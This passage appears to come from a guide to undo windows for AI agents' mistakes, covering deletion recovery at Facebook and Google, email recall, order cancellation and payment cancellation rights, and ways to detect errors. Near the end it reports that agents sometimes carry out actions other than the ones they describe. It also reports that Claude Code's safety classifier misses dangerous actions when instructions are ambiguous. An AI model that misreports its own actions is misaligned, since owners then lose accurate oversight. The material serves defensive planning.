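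Deleted data sometimes reappears without anyone restoring it. InfoQ's *Netflix Tackles Data Deletion at Scale with Centralized Platform Architecture* reports that Netflix's engineers have to guard against this happening after a wrong setting, a synchronisation fault or a long outage of one server. Their deletion platform continually looks for such failures, checks data marked for deletion before removing it, and keeps a dated journal from which engineers can recover data for 30 days. The engineers built it after a misplaced command during a late-night deployment caused a chain of data losses. They say it has since deleted 76.8 billion rows without a data loss incident, though this is the company's own count and would not include a mistake that nobody has noticed.

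### How Facebook enforces 90 days

DELF, Facebook's deletion system, shows how an organisation can keep recovery copies and still guarantee to delete them on time. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues describe a "restoration log" for each deletion.

1. The user deletes the account. DELF copies the account record into the log, deletes the record and returns control to the user. The photo still exists for the moment, but Facebook's products check that a photo's owner exists before they show it, so the photo disappears from view.
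2. In the background, DELF follows the links from the account to everything that must go with it. It writes a copy of each item and each link to the log before deleting the original, and notes its place in the order.
3. DELF encrypts every log entry. It keeps the key only in memory, switches to a new key each day and discards each key after 90 days.
4. If someone has to reverse the deletion, DELF reads the log backwards. It restores the photo first, then the phone number and finally the account. Because the products hide anything whose owner is missing, nobody sees a half-restored account.
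5. If DELF can't restore a piece that the account depends on, it doesn't restore the account. It keeps retrying failed restorations and reports them to an engineer.

The links matter as much as the items because they record which pieces belong together. Facebook's engineers lacked that record after the 2018 video bug.

DELF stores its log in systems that make their own backups, which Facebook keeps for 90 days. If DELF merely deleted a log entry on day 90, a backup made the day before could still contain it until about day 179. Because the entry is encrypted, that copy is unreadable once the key is gone.

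This precision makes an expiry hold hard to use. All of a day's log entries share a key, so keeping the key longer to protect one user's photos would also preserve the data everyone else deleted that day. Engineers who discover a mistake on day 85 would do better to restore the affected items before day 90 than to extend the period.

Each log entry expires separately, so a slow deletion leaves less time to restore everything once it finishes. In a sample of about 12 billion deletions that finished on one day in July 2019, 86 percent took 45 seconds or less. But deleting one account took 52 days, because a bug and a change in one of the databases had blocked the deletion for 45 of those days. DELF deletes the account record first, so that record's copy is also the first to expire. When the deletion finished, only 38 days remained to restore the whole account. Deleting one photo with a large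 number of linked items took more than 90 days, and the earliest copies had expired by the time it finished.

An agent's clean-up can have the same problem on a smaller scale. If the job runs for 20 days and the trash keeps files for 30, an owner who waits for the agent's final report has 10 days to check the first deleted files before they expire. The review period should therefore be measured from the first deletion.

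### Why changing data is expensive to keep

The cost of a recovery window depends on how much data the system deletes or overwrites, and the amount of live data can be a poor guide to that. Noer and Roth give the formula for Google's storage:

cost = length of window × amount deleted × storage price

Suppose a firm's program writes a 10-gigabyte report every hour and overwrites the previous one. The firm has only 10 gigabytes of live data, which cost 20 cents a month at the two cents per gigabyte that Noer and Roth used in 2024. But soft deletion also keeps the overwritten reports, which add up to 240 gigabytes a day.

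| Window | Old versions held | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1,680 GB | $34 |
| 30 days | 7,200 GB | $144 |
| 90 days | 21,600 GB | $432 |

A 10-gigabyte folder of contracts that nobody changes adds nothing to this bill. If an agent deletes the folder, keeping it for 90 days costs about 60 cents in total, and the firm may be unable to replace those documents any other way. The $432 a month pays for keeping hourly reports, which the program could produce again.

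Short-lived files have the same effect. Google charges for a deleted file until its recovery window ends, so with a seven-day window, a file deleted after one hour is billed for 169 hours. Renaming can also add to the bill. If an agent reorganises an archive by copying each file to a new name and deleting the old one, the system keeps a second copy of the archive until the window closes. Google Cloud recommends using its "move" command for renaming and keeping temporary files in separate buckets without soft deletion.

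Cost can also lead a provider to remove protection that the owner assumes is there. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other companies, announced that it would turn off Google's soft deletion on the buckets it creates, because the feature was unnecessary there and cost its customers extra. This may well be right for a platform with its own backups. But a customer who knows only Google's default would list a seven-day undo period for those buckets when the correct figure is zero.

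Noer and Roth recommend asking how important the data is, and whether another copy exists, before looking at the price. An owner who looks at price first might turn off soft deletion in the costliest buckets without realising that one of them, full of temporary exports, also holds the only signed copy of a lease. The owner should move the lease before turning soft deletion off.

### When restoring does new damage

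A copy of deleted data can become unsafe to restore well before it expires. Facebook users can log in with their phone numbers, so if a deleted account's number now belongs to another user, restoring the account would give two people a claim to the same login. DELF avoids this by restoring the number first and not restoring the account if the number is taken, even if the data has weeks left before it expires.

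Google's storage has milder versions of the same conflict. Nobody can restore a deleted bucket while a new bucket has its name. A restored file replaces any file that now has its name. Suppose an agent deletes a price list on Monday, a colleague writes a new one under the same name on Tuesday, and an administrator restores the old list on Wednesday. The colleague's version is then soft-deleted, so the administrator can still recover it if someone notices it is missing.

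When an agent edits a file instead of deleting it, people keep working in the damaged version. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of reversing such an edit. The first restores the whole saved file. The second restores it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. The third, a three-way merge, compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current file, then removes the agent's change and keeps everyone else's.

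Each method was run in four situations on four small text files that differed only in character set and line endings. That made 48 observations, and within each situation all four files gave the same result.

| After the agent's edit | Put the whole file back | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
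| Someone edited a different paragraph | Original restored, later work lost | No restoration, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| Someone edited the same line | Original restored, later work lost | No restoration, later work kept | No restoration, later work kept |
| The system had been unable to save a copy beforehand | Edit never allowed | Edit never allowed | Edit never allowed |

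In the eight cases with later work, the cautious method protected that work but left the agent's mistake in place. The merge corrected the mistake and kept the work in four cases, and in the other four it stopped so that a person could decide.

In their tests on databases and code, undoing an agent's work caused similar damage that a simple check would miss. In the database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted that row, but a test that only compares the database before and after would count this as a perfect recovery, because the database was back in its original state. In Git, the undo command removes the most recent saved change, so when a colleague had saved a change after the agent, the command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in.

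These experiments show that the damage can happen but don't measure how often it does. The researchers chose the situations, and the 48 observations come from only 12 combinations of method and situation. The later edit was always complete before the recovery began, so the tests didn't cover two people saving at the same moment. They also didn't cover expired copies or changed permissions. A merge can also produce a file that makes no sense. If the agent changes a price in one paragraph and a colleague then calculates a discount from it in another, removing the agent's edit leaves a discount based on a price that no longer appears.

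When a document is in active use, the time in which it can be restored without losing newer work can be much shorter than the recovery window. Suppose colleagues edit a shared file every 10 days on average, at random times. Two days after the agent's mistake, the chance that nobody has edited the file since is exp(−2/10), or 82 percent. After 30 days, it is exp(−30/10), or 5 percent. Extending the window from 30 days to 90 would preserve the old version for longer, but anyone restoring it in those extra days would almost certainly have to combine it with newer work by hand.

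The safest routine is to restore the old version under a different name, save a copy of the current one, and compare the two before replacing anything. This takes longer than pressing "restore", so the owner should include it in the response time.

### When the required window exceeds the permitted one

The required window is the value of D + R that the owner wants to cover. The permitted window is the shortest of three limits: the product's maximum, the longest period the firm's privacy rules allow, and the longest period the firm is willing to pay for. If the required window is longer than the permitted one, the remedy depends on which limit is the shortest.

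1. **Make a separate copy if the product or the price sets the limit.** The copy should contain only the items that need the extra time, and the agent's credentials shouldn't reach it. A separate copy is no way around a privacy limit, because the same law applies to it. But if another law obliges the firm to keep the item, the firm can hold it as a record for that purpose, with access limited to the people who need it.

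2. **Take away the agent's right to delete.** The agent can move items to a holding folder that only a person can empty. The recovery window doesn't start until that person empties it, so a 30-day trash comes on top of however long the items were in the folder. This suits data that the firm still has a reason to keep. For a confirmed erasure request it only adds delay.

3. **Find mistakes sooner.** If the permitted window is 14 days, a reviewer needs up to two days to read each list of deletions and restoring takes one, the system has to produce a list at least every 11 days. This works under any of the three limits, as long as a reviewer could recognise the mistake from the list.

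4. **Treat the deletion as permanent.** If none of the other measures closes the gap, the owner should enter the window as zero for planning, even though some mistakes will turn up in time. Every check then has to happen before the agent acts.

A firm might use an agent to manage its tax records and its design team's draft images. The tax records need an undo period of about 13 months, but the trash keeps files for only 30 days. The product sets that limit and the firm has to keep the records anyway, so it makes a separate copy before each clean-up. The drafts need 60 days, but they change so often that the firm will pay for only 14. It has the agent put unwanted drafts in a holding folder, which the lead designer empties at the end of each project.

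The third kind is customers' records that the agent erases on request. An error might not surface for a year, until the customer whose record was wrongly erased places another order, but the firm's privacy rules allow an undo period of only seven days. Keeping a separate copy would break those rules, and a holding folder would delay erasure for people who are entitled to it. A reviewer given a list of erased names couldn't tell which one was wrong without checking the original requests. The firm therefore treats these erasures as permanent and has an employee compare each request with the record before the agent erases it.

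## Sent messages, orders and payments

A firm can usually decide how long its deleted files stay recoverable, even if the law caps the period. It has much less control over the undo period once an agent's action reaches somebody outside the firm. An email provider decides how many seconds it holds a message before sending it, a shop decides when to start packing an order, and a regulator decides how long a customer has to cancel a transfer. These windows last from a few seconds to a few months. The firm can rarely extend them, but it can change what happens before the agent acts.

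### Holding a message and recalling one

People use "unsend" for two different features. A held send, such as Gmail's "Undo", stops the message before anyone receives it. A recall starts after delivery and tries to delete the copies in the recipients' mailboxes, but it can't remove what someone has already read.

Gmail lets the user hold a sent email for 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. After that, the email can't be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Outlook's hold depends on the version. The limit is 10 seconds in the new Outlook for Windows, according to Microsoft's *Schedule, send, and delay email*, while Outlook for Mac allows two minutes, according to Microsoft's *Undo Send in Outlook for Mac*.

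| Where the user presses "Send" | Longest hold | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 30 seconds | 5 seconds unless the user changes it |
| Outlook.com | 10 seconds | Only if the user turns it on |
| New Outlook for Windows | 10 seconds | Only if the user turns it on |
| New Outlook for Mac | 120 seconds | Microsoft 365 subscribers only |

The older "classic" Outlook for Windows can also delay all outgoing mail by up to two hours with a rule. An adviser on Microsoft Q&A, the company's support forum, told a customer that the new version has no such rule, although users can still schedule emails one at a time. A firm that upgrades can therefore go from a two-hour delay to a ten-second one. Add-ons can also remove the delay. Playbooks, a browser extension, disables Gmail's cancel option when its Gmail integration and tracking are on.

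Recall has a much longer window. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) gives the default maximum age of a recallable message as 365 days, which administrators can change to anything from five minutes to ten years. Once a recall starts, the service keeps trying to delete the message from each mailbox for up to 24 hours. Microsoft still tells Outlook users that recall works only on unopened messages, but its guide for administrators, *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, calls that out of date. By default, recall now deletes read messages too.

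An email can be recalled for a year, but this removes only the copy in the mailbox. Suppose an agent emails 40 colleagues, who open the message at random times, on average three hours after it arrives. About two will have read it if somebody recalls it after ten minutes, and about 11 if somebody recalls it after an hour. If the email contained a colleague's salary, recalling it could prevent the disclosure only until the first person opened it.

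Recall also doesn't retrieve copies that a recipient forwarded by hand, and for years it worked only inside one organisation. In July 2026, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* described an extension to other organisations that use Microsoft 365. The extension is off by default, and according to Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online*, the receiving organisation has to add the sender's organisation to its allow list. Few customers will have done that for a supplier, so the owner should enter the recall window as zero for mail to customers.

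Microsoft's message-tracing tool gives every recall request the status "Failed", even when the recall succeeded, because the service discards each request after processing it. The true result appears one level down, in the details, so a monitoring program that reads only the status would report that all 40 recalls had failed. If the agent sends from a shared mailbox, nobody can open the normal recall report, because that requires signing in as the mailbox, which isn't possible.

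Recipients get no notice of a recall unless an administrator turns notices on, so a colleague who read the wrong meeting time before the email was recalled will still turn up at the wrong time. A correction that states the mistake is often more useful than a recall, and it also reaches people outside the organisation.

Chat services mostly offer the second kind of unsend. In August 2022, WhatsApp extended the time senders have to delete a message for everyone to a little over two days. But the message reaches the recipient's phone immediately, and the recipient may read it long before the sender deletes it.

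### Mail that a program sends

The holds in the table are features of the interfaces people use to write email. An agent usually sends email through an API instead, and nothing in Google's or Microsoft's documentation suggests that the holds apply there.

Google has two commands that programs can use to send email, one for a new message and one for an existing draft. Google's *Sending Email* explains both without mentioning a cancellation period, and Google's reference for the first command lists no setting for a delay. Microsoft's equivalent creates and sends the email in a single call. According to Microsoft, the service saves the message, signals its delivery system to collect it, moves it to "Sent Items", applies the organisation's policies and passes it on. These steps include no pause for an undo, and the program is not involved after the first.

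Neither company says explicitly that API mail skips the hold. The owner can check in a minute by setting the user's hold to its maximum, having the agent email a test address, and comparing the time of the command with the time of arrival. Until then, the undo period goes on the list as zero. An agent that sends mail through a browser, as a person would, may get the 30 seconds, but the "Undo" link then appears on a screen that only the agent is using.

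Programs can add a delay of their own. PnP's *Send a delayed message*, a sample script by Martin Macháček, notes that Microsoft's mail API has no ordinary property for this and shows a workaround. The script adds a given number of minutes to the current time and attaches the result to the message as an extra property, which Outlook recognises as the earliest sending time. An owner who uses this method should check that somebody can find and delete a waiting message, because otherwise the delay won't prevent the mistake.

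A simpler method is to let the agent write drafts and have someone or something else send them. Drafts have no time limit, so if the reviewer is ill for a week, the emails wait, whereas a timed hold would send them all without review. Google now runs a Gmail server for AI agents, and the actions it describes for them are creating drafts and labelling messages. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* warns that these drafts can't yet include attachments, so an agent that sends invoices would need another method.

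Whether an agent can only draft email depends on its permissions as well as its tool. Microsoft's *Mail.ReadWrite* permission lets a program create drafts but not send them. It also lets the program delete email, so the owner should add those deletions to the list of commands. Google's draft tool accepts any of three permissions, all of which also allow sending through the ordinary API. An agent that can run its own code could use the draft tool's token to send mail directly, much as the agent at PocketOS found that a token for managing domains could delete a database.

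### Forty emails and a 30-second hold

Suppose an agent emails 40 customers about a change to their orders, and each email is 150 words long. A person reading 240 words a minute would need 25 minutes to read all 6,000 words.

Gmail can hold sent emails for up to 30 seconds. If an agent sends 40 at once, a reviewer who starts immediately can read 120 words before they all leave, which is less than one email. Sending them one at a time barely helps, because each takes 37.5 seconds to read. Outlook for Mac's two-minute hold is long enough to read three of the 40.

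The hold has to cover more than reading. The reviewer may be doing something else when the emails arrive, and stopping the bad ones takes time as well:

hold needed = time until the reviewer looks + reading time + time to cancel

If cancelling takes five minutes in all, the hold depends mostly on where the reviewer is.

| When the reviewer starts | Hold needed |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 30 minutes |
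| Within an hour | 90 minutes |
| After a three-hour meeting | 3.5 hours |
| 16 hours later, the next morning | 16.5 hours |

These figures are for a reviewer who can spot a mistake just by reading the email. If the reviewer also has to compare each email with the customer's order, and that takes another minute each time, the review takes 40 minutes longer and the hold has to be 130 minutes instead of 90.

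If an agent writes emails faster than a reviewer can read them, some will eventually go out unread, however long each one is held. A reviewer who spends 37.5 seconds on each email can read at most 96 an hour, working without a break. If the agent writes 120 an hour, the unread pile grows by 24 every hour.

A long hold also delays emails that can't wait. Suppose two of the 40 tell customers that a technician will arrive within the hour. A 90-minute hold makes them useless, and each causes a wasted visit that costs the firm $40. Suppose also that 2 percent of the emails contain a mistake that costs $100 to fix, that the reviewer catches 70 percent of these mistakes, and that the reviewer's time costs $30 an hour.

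| Plan | Mistakes prevented | Reading time | Late urgent mail | Net result per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold all 40 | $56 | −$12.50 | −$80 | −$36.50 |
| Hold the 38 routine emails only | $53 | −$12 | $0 | +$41 |

The numbers are invented, but it is common for delaying a few urgent messages to do more harm than the whole review prevents. The agent can send the two urgent messages to someone's phone for an immediate answer, which takes 75 seconds of reading. The agent shouldn't decide alone what counts as urgent, because a message it mislabels could then skip the review. A fixed rule, such as "visits due today", is harder to get wrong.

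A program can use a hold that is too short for a person. In 30 seconds it can check every recipient against the customer list, look for two customers' details in one email and compare each price with the order, but it can't tell whether an apology sounds sarcastic. If the program catches 60 percent of mistakes and the reviewer catches 70 percent of the rest, 12 percent get through, or about one mistake in every ten batches of 40. Since API mail seems to have no hold at all, the check has to run on the drafts, before the agent or anyone else sends them.

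### Orders that can be cancelled until something happens

When a cancellation period ends at an event, as Amazon's does when shipping begins, it can last minutes or days. The owner can't give W a single value, but can work out the share of orders that could be cancelled in time. If a warehouse starts packing new orders every two hours, an order placed at a random moment stays cancellable for an hour on average. A buyer who needs 30 minutes to notice the mistake and cancel would be in time for 75 percent of orders.

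A cancellation period that ends when packing starts can also work in the buyer's favour. If the warehouse closes at 18:00 on Friday and reopens at 8:00 on Monday, an order placed at 18:05 on Friday stays cancellable for almost 62 hours. The 48-hour deletion window, by contrast, runs out over the same weekend. But large retailers pack around the clock, so an owner who doesn't know the shop's timetable should assume there are only minutes to cancel.

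The law sometimes gives buyers more time to cancel after an order ships. The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases without giving a reason. The period starts when goods arrive or, for a service, when the buyer agrees to the contract. If the seller fails to tell the buyer about this right, the period can run up to 12 months longer.

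The 14-day withdrawal period begins at delivery, so the buyer has more than 14 days from the agent's mistake. If an agent orders the wrong printer on 1 June and it arrives on 5 June, the buyer has until 19 June to withdraw, 18 days after the order. The buyer will probably notice the mistake in time, on opening the box. But if the box is left unopened in a storeroom for three weeks, the right to withdraw will have expired before anyone sees the printer.

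Some of the things people most often delegate to an agent fall under the directive's exceptions. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms or event tickets for a fixed date, goods made to order, or food that spoils quickly. A buyer can also lose the right once a download starts, if they agreed to that. Passenger transport has separate rules.

The US Department of Transportation requires airlines either to let customers cancel a flight without penalty for 24 hours after booking or to hold a seat at the quoted fare for 24 hours without payment. The airline chooses which to offer. The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure, so it doesn't cover a flight that an agent books on Monday for that Thursday. It also binds only airlines, so an online travel agency may have different terms.

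| | Amazon order | EU withdrawal from a purchase of goods | US flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | At the order | At delivery | At the booking |
| Window ends | When shipping begins | After 14 days | After 24 hours |
| First good chance to notice | Confirmation email | Opening the parcel | Confirmation email |
| Common gap | Fast dispatch | Fixed-date bookings, custom goods | Departure within seven days |

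A confirmation email helps only if a person sees it. An agent with access to the mailbox may file the email as soon as it arrives, or the seller may send it to an inbox that the owner set up for the agent and never checks. The owner would then notice the wrong flight from the calendar or the card statement, well after the 24 hours have passed. Sending every confirmation to the traveler, with the date and destination in the subject line, can cut the time it takes to notice a mistake from weeks to hours at no cost.

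The EU right protects only consumers, meaning people who buy for private purposes. A firm whose agent orders office printers gets whatever period the seller's terms allow. Laws and shops' terms change, so the owner should read the current version for each kind of purchase and note the date.

### Cancelling a payment and disputing one

In the United States, a consumer who sends money abroad can cancel the transfer within 30 minutes of paying or authorising the payment. This rule is in *§ 1005.34 Procedures for cancellation and refund of remittance transfers*, a regulation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). If the provider receives the request in time, it must refund the full amount, including fees and in most cases taxes, within three business days.

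The sender's right to cancel within 30 minutes ends early if the recipient collects the money or it reaches their account, so a transfer that arrives in two minutes can be cancelled only during those two minutes. The provider has to honour the 30-minute period even outside its opening hours, although it can refuse new transfers near closing time. A cancellation request must identify the sender and the transfer. The agent should save the confirmation number and the provider's phone number where a person can find them, because looking for them can use up much of the half hour.

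Scheduling the payment in advance can give the owner much longer to cancel it. Under a related provision, reproduced in the unofficial *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, a sender who schedules a transfer at least three business days ahead can cancel it until three business days before the transfer date. If an agent sets up a transfer on Monday 1 June for Monday 15 June, the owner can cancel until Wednesday 10 June, which is nine days instead of 30 minutes. This only requires planning ahead. The agent should schedule the transfer well over three business days ahead, because one scheduled exactly three business days ahead may leave only the rest of the same day to cancel.

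Rights to dispute a payment last longer than rights to cancel it, but they cover fewer mistakes. Under the CFPB's *Remittance Rule* (2012), senders can report an error up to 180 days after the money was due to arrive. But an error here is generally the provider's, such as paying out too little or too late. If the agent asked for $5,000 when the owner meant $500, and the provider sent $5,000 as instructed, the provider made no error. The owner then has only the 30-minute cancellation period.

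Credit cards have a similar gap. A US cardholder has 60 days to report a billing error in writing, counted from when the card company sent the first statement showing it. If the agent buys something on 3 June and the statement goes out on 30 June, the deadline is 29 August, 87 days after the purchase. This starting point is unusually good for the cardholder, because the statement gives them a chance to notice the charge. Billing errors include charges that nobody authorised and goods that never arrived, but not a coffee grinder that arrived exactly as the agent ordered it when the user wanted a cheaper one.

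The user might argue that the agent had no authority to buy that grinder. For debit cards and bank transfers, US rules define an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card or login to, until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if a relative or co-worker given this access spends more than the consumer allowed.

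An AI agent with the user's card details looks a lot like that co-worker. The rules predate such agents and refer to a "person", so a user could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover software. But a bank could reply that the agent is then a tool the user paid with, so the transfer still wasn't unauthorised. The user probably has a better case if a criminal hijacked the agent or stole the card details from it. Users can't count on the 60 days for ordinary mistakes, but they can reduce the possible loss in advance by giving the agent a separate card with a low limit.

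If an agent starts buying the wrong things, the owner should switch it off and immediately tell the bank that the agent may no longer use the account. Under the rule that covers borrowed cards, this notice can protect the owner against later transfers. Blocking or replacing the card may not stop a recurring purchase the agent has already set up, so the owner should also cancel it with the seller.

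These consumer protections often don't extend to a firm's accounts. A firm that lets an agent pay foreign suppliers doesn't have the 30-minute right, which covers only transfers for personal, family or household purposes. Its bank may agree to recall a payment, but the recipient's bank or the recipient may have to consent. The firm should ask its bank about recalls before the agent makes its first payment.

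### What a cancellation, a return and a refund give back

A product may present all of these as "undo", yet they leave the owner in different positions.

| Remedy | What it restores | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling a held email | Everything, since nobody received it | A short delay |
| Recalling an email | The mailbox, in part | Whatever people read or forwarded |
| Cancelling an order before dispatch | The money, and no parcel leaves | The time lost, and perhaps a sale price that has ended |
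| Returning goods | The money, often minus postage | Days without the right item |
| Refund alone | The money | The event itself |
| Successful card dispute | The money | Possibly a seller who won't serve the buyer again |

Only the remedy in the first row is always restoration. Cancelling an order is close to restoration if the buyer did nothing else in the meantime. The remedies in the lower rows are compensation, and how well they work depends on what the owner lost. If an agent orders the wrong flowers for a funeral, a full refund a week later returns the money but doesn't get the right flowers to the funeral.

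When an agent takes several steps at once, cancelling one may not undo the others. Suppose a user asks for an earlier flight. The agent cancels the existing ticket, books a new one and gets the date wrong. The user notices within 24 hours and cancels the new ticket for a full refund, but the old seat may have gone to someone else, and its price may have doubled. The agent should make and confirm the new booking before it cancels the old one, even if the user briefly pays for both.

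Considering what it would take to compensate for a mistake can help the owner decide how much delay is worthwhile. Returning a $30 cable takes perhaps $5 in postage and ten minutes, so reviewing every such order would take more effort than dealing with the mistakes. A non-refundable $900 hotel room can't be returned, and reviewing the booking takes the same few minutes, so the delay is easier to justify.

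### Hold, check, batch or ask

For each kind of outside action, the owner can compare the undo period with the time it would realistically take to notice a mistake and respond, then choose one or more of four steps.

**Holding an action longer** before it takes effect works if the owner controls the delay and the action can wait. For example, the agent can save emails as drafts, schedule transfers for later, or fill a basket without paying. The hold helps only if somebody checks the action during that time, so the owner should name who will check and at what hour.

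An automatic check works for mistakes that a rule can describe, such as a recipient outside the customer list, a delivery address in the wrong country, or a second payment of the same invoice. The check takes seconds, so it can finish within almost any undo period. It prevents the mistake only if the program can stop the action as well as report it.

Batching reduces interruptions for the reviewer. If the agent leaves its routine emails in drafts and the reviewer reads them at 11:00 and 16:00, an email written between those times waits at most five hours, and the reviewer is interrupted twice instead of 40 times. Orders can wait in a basket in the same way, but prices and stock may change before the reviewer checks them.

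When the undo period is too short for anyone to react, the owner can't extend it and no rule would catch the mistake, the only remaining safeguard is for the agent to ask before acting. For example, money sent by immediate transfer to a new recipient may arrive within minutes, and the 180-day error procedure wouldn't cover a wrong instruction.

| Action | Window to plan with | Sensible step |
|---|---|---|
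| 38 routine customer emails through an API | Zero | Check the drafts automatically, then batch |
| Two emails about visits due today | Zero | Ask by phone |
| $30 cable from a large retailer | Minutes, then a return | Check address and price, then let the agent order |
| Flight in three weeks, booked with an airline that allows free cancellation | 24 hours | Send the confirmation to the traveller |
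| Flight in three days | Zero | Ask first |
| Transfer abroad to a relative, due in two weeks | 30 minutes if sent now, over a week if scheduled | Schedule it and review the list |
| Immediate transfer to a new recipient | Minutes | Ask first |

An action can move to another row when a detail changes. A flight booked eight days before departure has a 24-hour cancellation window, but if the agent spends two days comparing fares, the departure is only six days away when it books and there is no window. The agent should work out the window from the departure date, seller and route just before it books, and stop to ask if there is none.

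## Finding mistakes before the window closes

An owner who can't lengthen a recovery window can still save more data by finding mistakes sooner. A mistake must be found by the detection deadline, which falls W − R after the mistaken action. A check helps only if someone reads and understands its result before that deadline.

| Recovery window | Response time | Detection deadline | A schedule that meets it |
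|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 3 hours | Hour 45 | A daily check, with someone on call at weekends |
| 7 days | 1 day | Day 6 | A list of deletions every 4 days, with 2 days to read it |
| 30 days | 3 days | Day 27 | A weekly list with 2 days to read it, which allows three reviews |

The response time should come from a slow case, not an average one. If a response takes two days, as it did at PocketOS, a 48-hour window leaves no time for detection.

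Google and Facebook developed the volume alerts, consistency checks and deletion heuristics described below before AI agents were common. Evidence on how well people and programs review agents' actions is newer and mostly comes from coding and web tasks, not office clean-ups.

### Comparing the action with the instruction

A program can compare an agent's command with the user's request within seconds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this in its "auto mode". Before the agent acts, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) examines the record of the session and blocks commands that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure in the company's tests of its own product. Of 1,053 dangerous commands in those tests, human testers caught 143 (13.6 percent) and the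 classifier blocked 937 (89 percent), according to the software vendor Hyrax.

An owner could also run such a comparison on the log of deletions just after the agent makes them, when nearly all of the recovery window remains. This would catch an agent that deletes invoices when the user asked it to rename them. The comparison is less reliable when instructions are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode, used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the target or the level of risk was not. Auto mode's classifier missed a much larger share of dangerous actions than the 17 percent Anthropic had reported for ordinary use, particularly because it didn't monitor file edits.

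Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intent is ambiguous or the model knows too little about the environment. Both problems arise with an instruction like "Tidy the shared drive." Deleting a folder of leftover drafts fits that instruction, and only someone who knows that the folder contains tax records can see the mistake.

The comparison should use the storage system's log, because an agent's description of its work can be wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports a formative study in which the most frequent agent error was carrying out a different action from the one the agent had listed.

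This check gives no signal when it misses a mistake, so the owner has to find its failures another way. If the system records every deletion the check passed, the owner can count how many a later check or a complaint showed to be wrong.

### Alerts on deletion volume

Counting deletions can reveal a sudden mass deletion. Google suggests an alert that fires when the deletion rate across all users passes an extreme threshold, such as ten times the 95th percentile (the level the rate stays below 95 percent of the time). Its engineers prefer this to a separate alert for each user, because one person's deletions naturally vary a lot over time.

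Suppose a firm's agents together delete fewer than 400 items on 95 days out of 100. The alert would fire at 4,000 items in a day, so it would catch an agent that starts to empty an archive of 20,000 files. It would miss the deletion of a tax folder with 60 files, or an agent that deletes three invoices a night. If the owner lowered the threshold to 60 items, the alert would go off on most working days.

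A small firm could add an alert for any folder that loses more than half its files in one day. That would catch the tax folder, but also every folder the agent was right to delete, so the owner should limit the alert to folders that contain records.

An alert that never fires may mean that nothing has gone wrong, or that somebody has muted it. The owner can test the alert by deleting a few thousand dummy files. If it fires at every quarterly clean-up, people will learn to dismiss it, and they may do the same when it fires for a real mistake.

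### Checking that the data still fits together

A validator is a program that regularly checks whether stored data obeys a rule that should always hold. Google Drive's validators check that the files in storage match the folder listings and automatically repair any mismatch. In 2013, these repairs let engineers wait until Monday to fix the cause of a fault that could otherwise have been an all-hands emergency.

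Gmail runs most of its validators every day, and each has found real problems. Its developers count on them to reveal bugs that make stored data inconsistent within 24 hours of the bugs appearing. The largest validator has too much data to check in a day, so Gmail splits the work into 10 to 14 parts and checks one each day, which means a full pass takes up to two weeks.

A full pass that takes 10 to 14 days would be too slow for a short recovery window. If a fault must be detected by day 6 and is equally likely to be in any part, a 14-day pass reaches it in time 43 percent of the time, and a 10-day pass 60 percent. With a deadline of day 27, either pass reaches every part in time. Google advises services that outgrow a daily check to keep looking for the most disastrous faults every day and to run the more thorough checks less often.

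Google warns that most small engineering teams don't have the resources to build a full validation system, but a short script can still help a small firm. Every night, the script could confirm that the shared drive has a non-empty tax folder for each of the last seven years. In the earlier example, this would have revealed the deletion on 6 March instead of 10 January. A similar script could check that every invoice number in the accounts has a matching file.

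Such checks miss anything their rules don't cover. For example, a script that looks only for a file's name will miss a blank spreadsheet saved over a full one. But with too many rules, harmless changes can fail validation, and according to Google, engineers then abandon it altogether. The company recommends checking only for errors that would be devastating for users.

If a script reports only the problems it finds, its owner can't tell whether it has found nothing wrong or has stopped running. The script should send the owner a short message every morning, even when it finds no problems, and the owner should treat a missing message as an alarm.

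### Deletions that spread too far

DELF, Facebook's deletion system, looks for deletions that spread to data that should have been kept. For each type of link between two items, developers specify whether deleting one item should also delete the other. For example, deleting an account should delete the photos its owner posted, but not the photos they liked. DELF then compares the developers' choices with how people use the links. If the photo usually existed before the link, or if many accounts link to the same photo, deleting an account should probably remove the link but keep the photo.

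Cohn-Gordon and colleagues tested these heuristics, or rules of thumb, on 4,000 types of link from deletions in January 2020. Deletion should have spread across half of the types and stopped at the other half. The heuristics found 89.5 percent of the types where deletion should stop (recall), and 93.0 percent of the types they picked out were correct (precision).

In everyday use, a larger share of the warnings could be false, because the sample was split evenly and developers' mistakes are much rarer than that. The published rates imply that the heuristics wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the links where deletion should spread. If developers set 1,000 links to spread deletions and got 24 wrong, close to the 2.4 percent error rate measured among Facebook's developers, the heuristics would flag about 21 of the 24 mistakes and 66 of the 976 correct settings. Only about a quarter of the warnings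 would then be right.

The true share of correct warnings may be higher, because the test treated the developers' choices as correct and some apparent false alarms may have been real mistakes. Facebook's privacy team reviewed 91 warnings about the opposite mistake, in which a deletion leaves behind data it should have removed, and confirmed 66. The share matters because, in the experience of Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, developers are likely to ignore all the warnings once too many are wrong.

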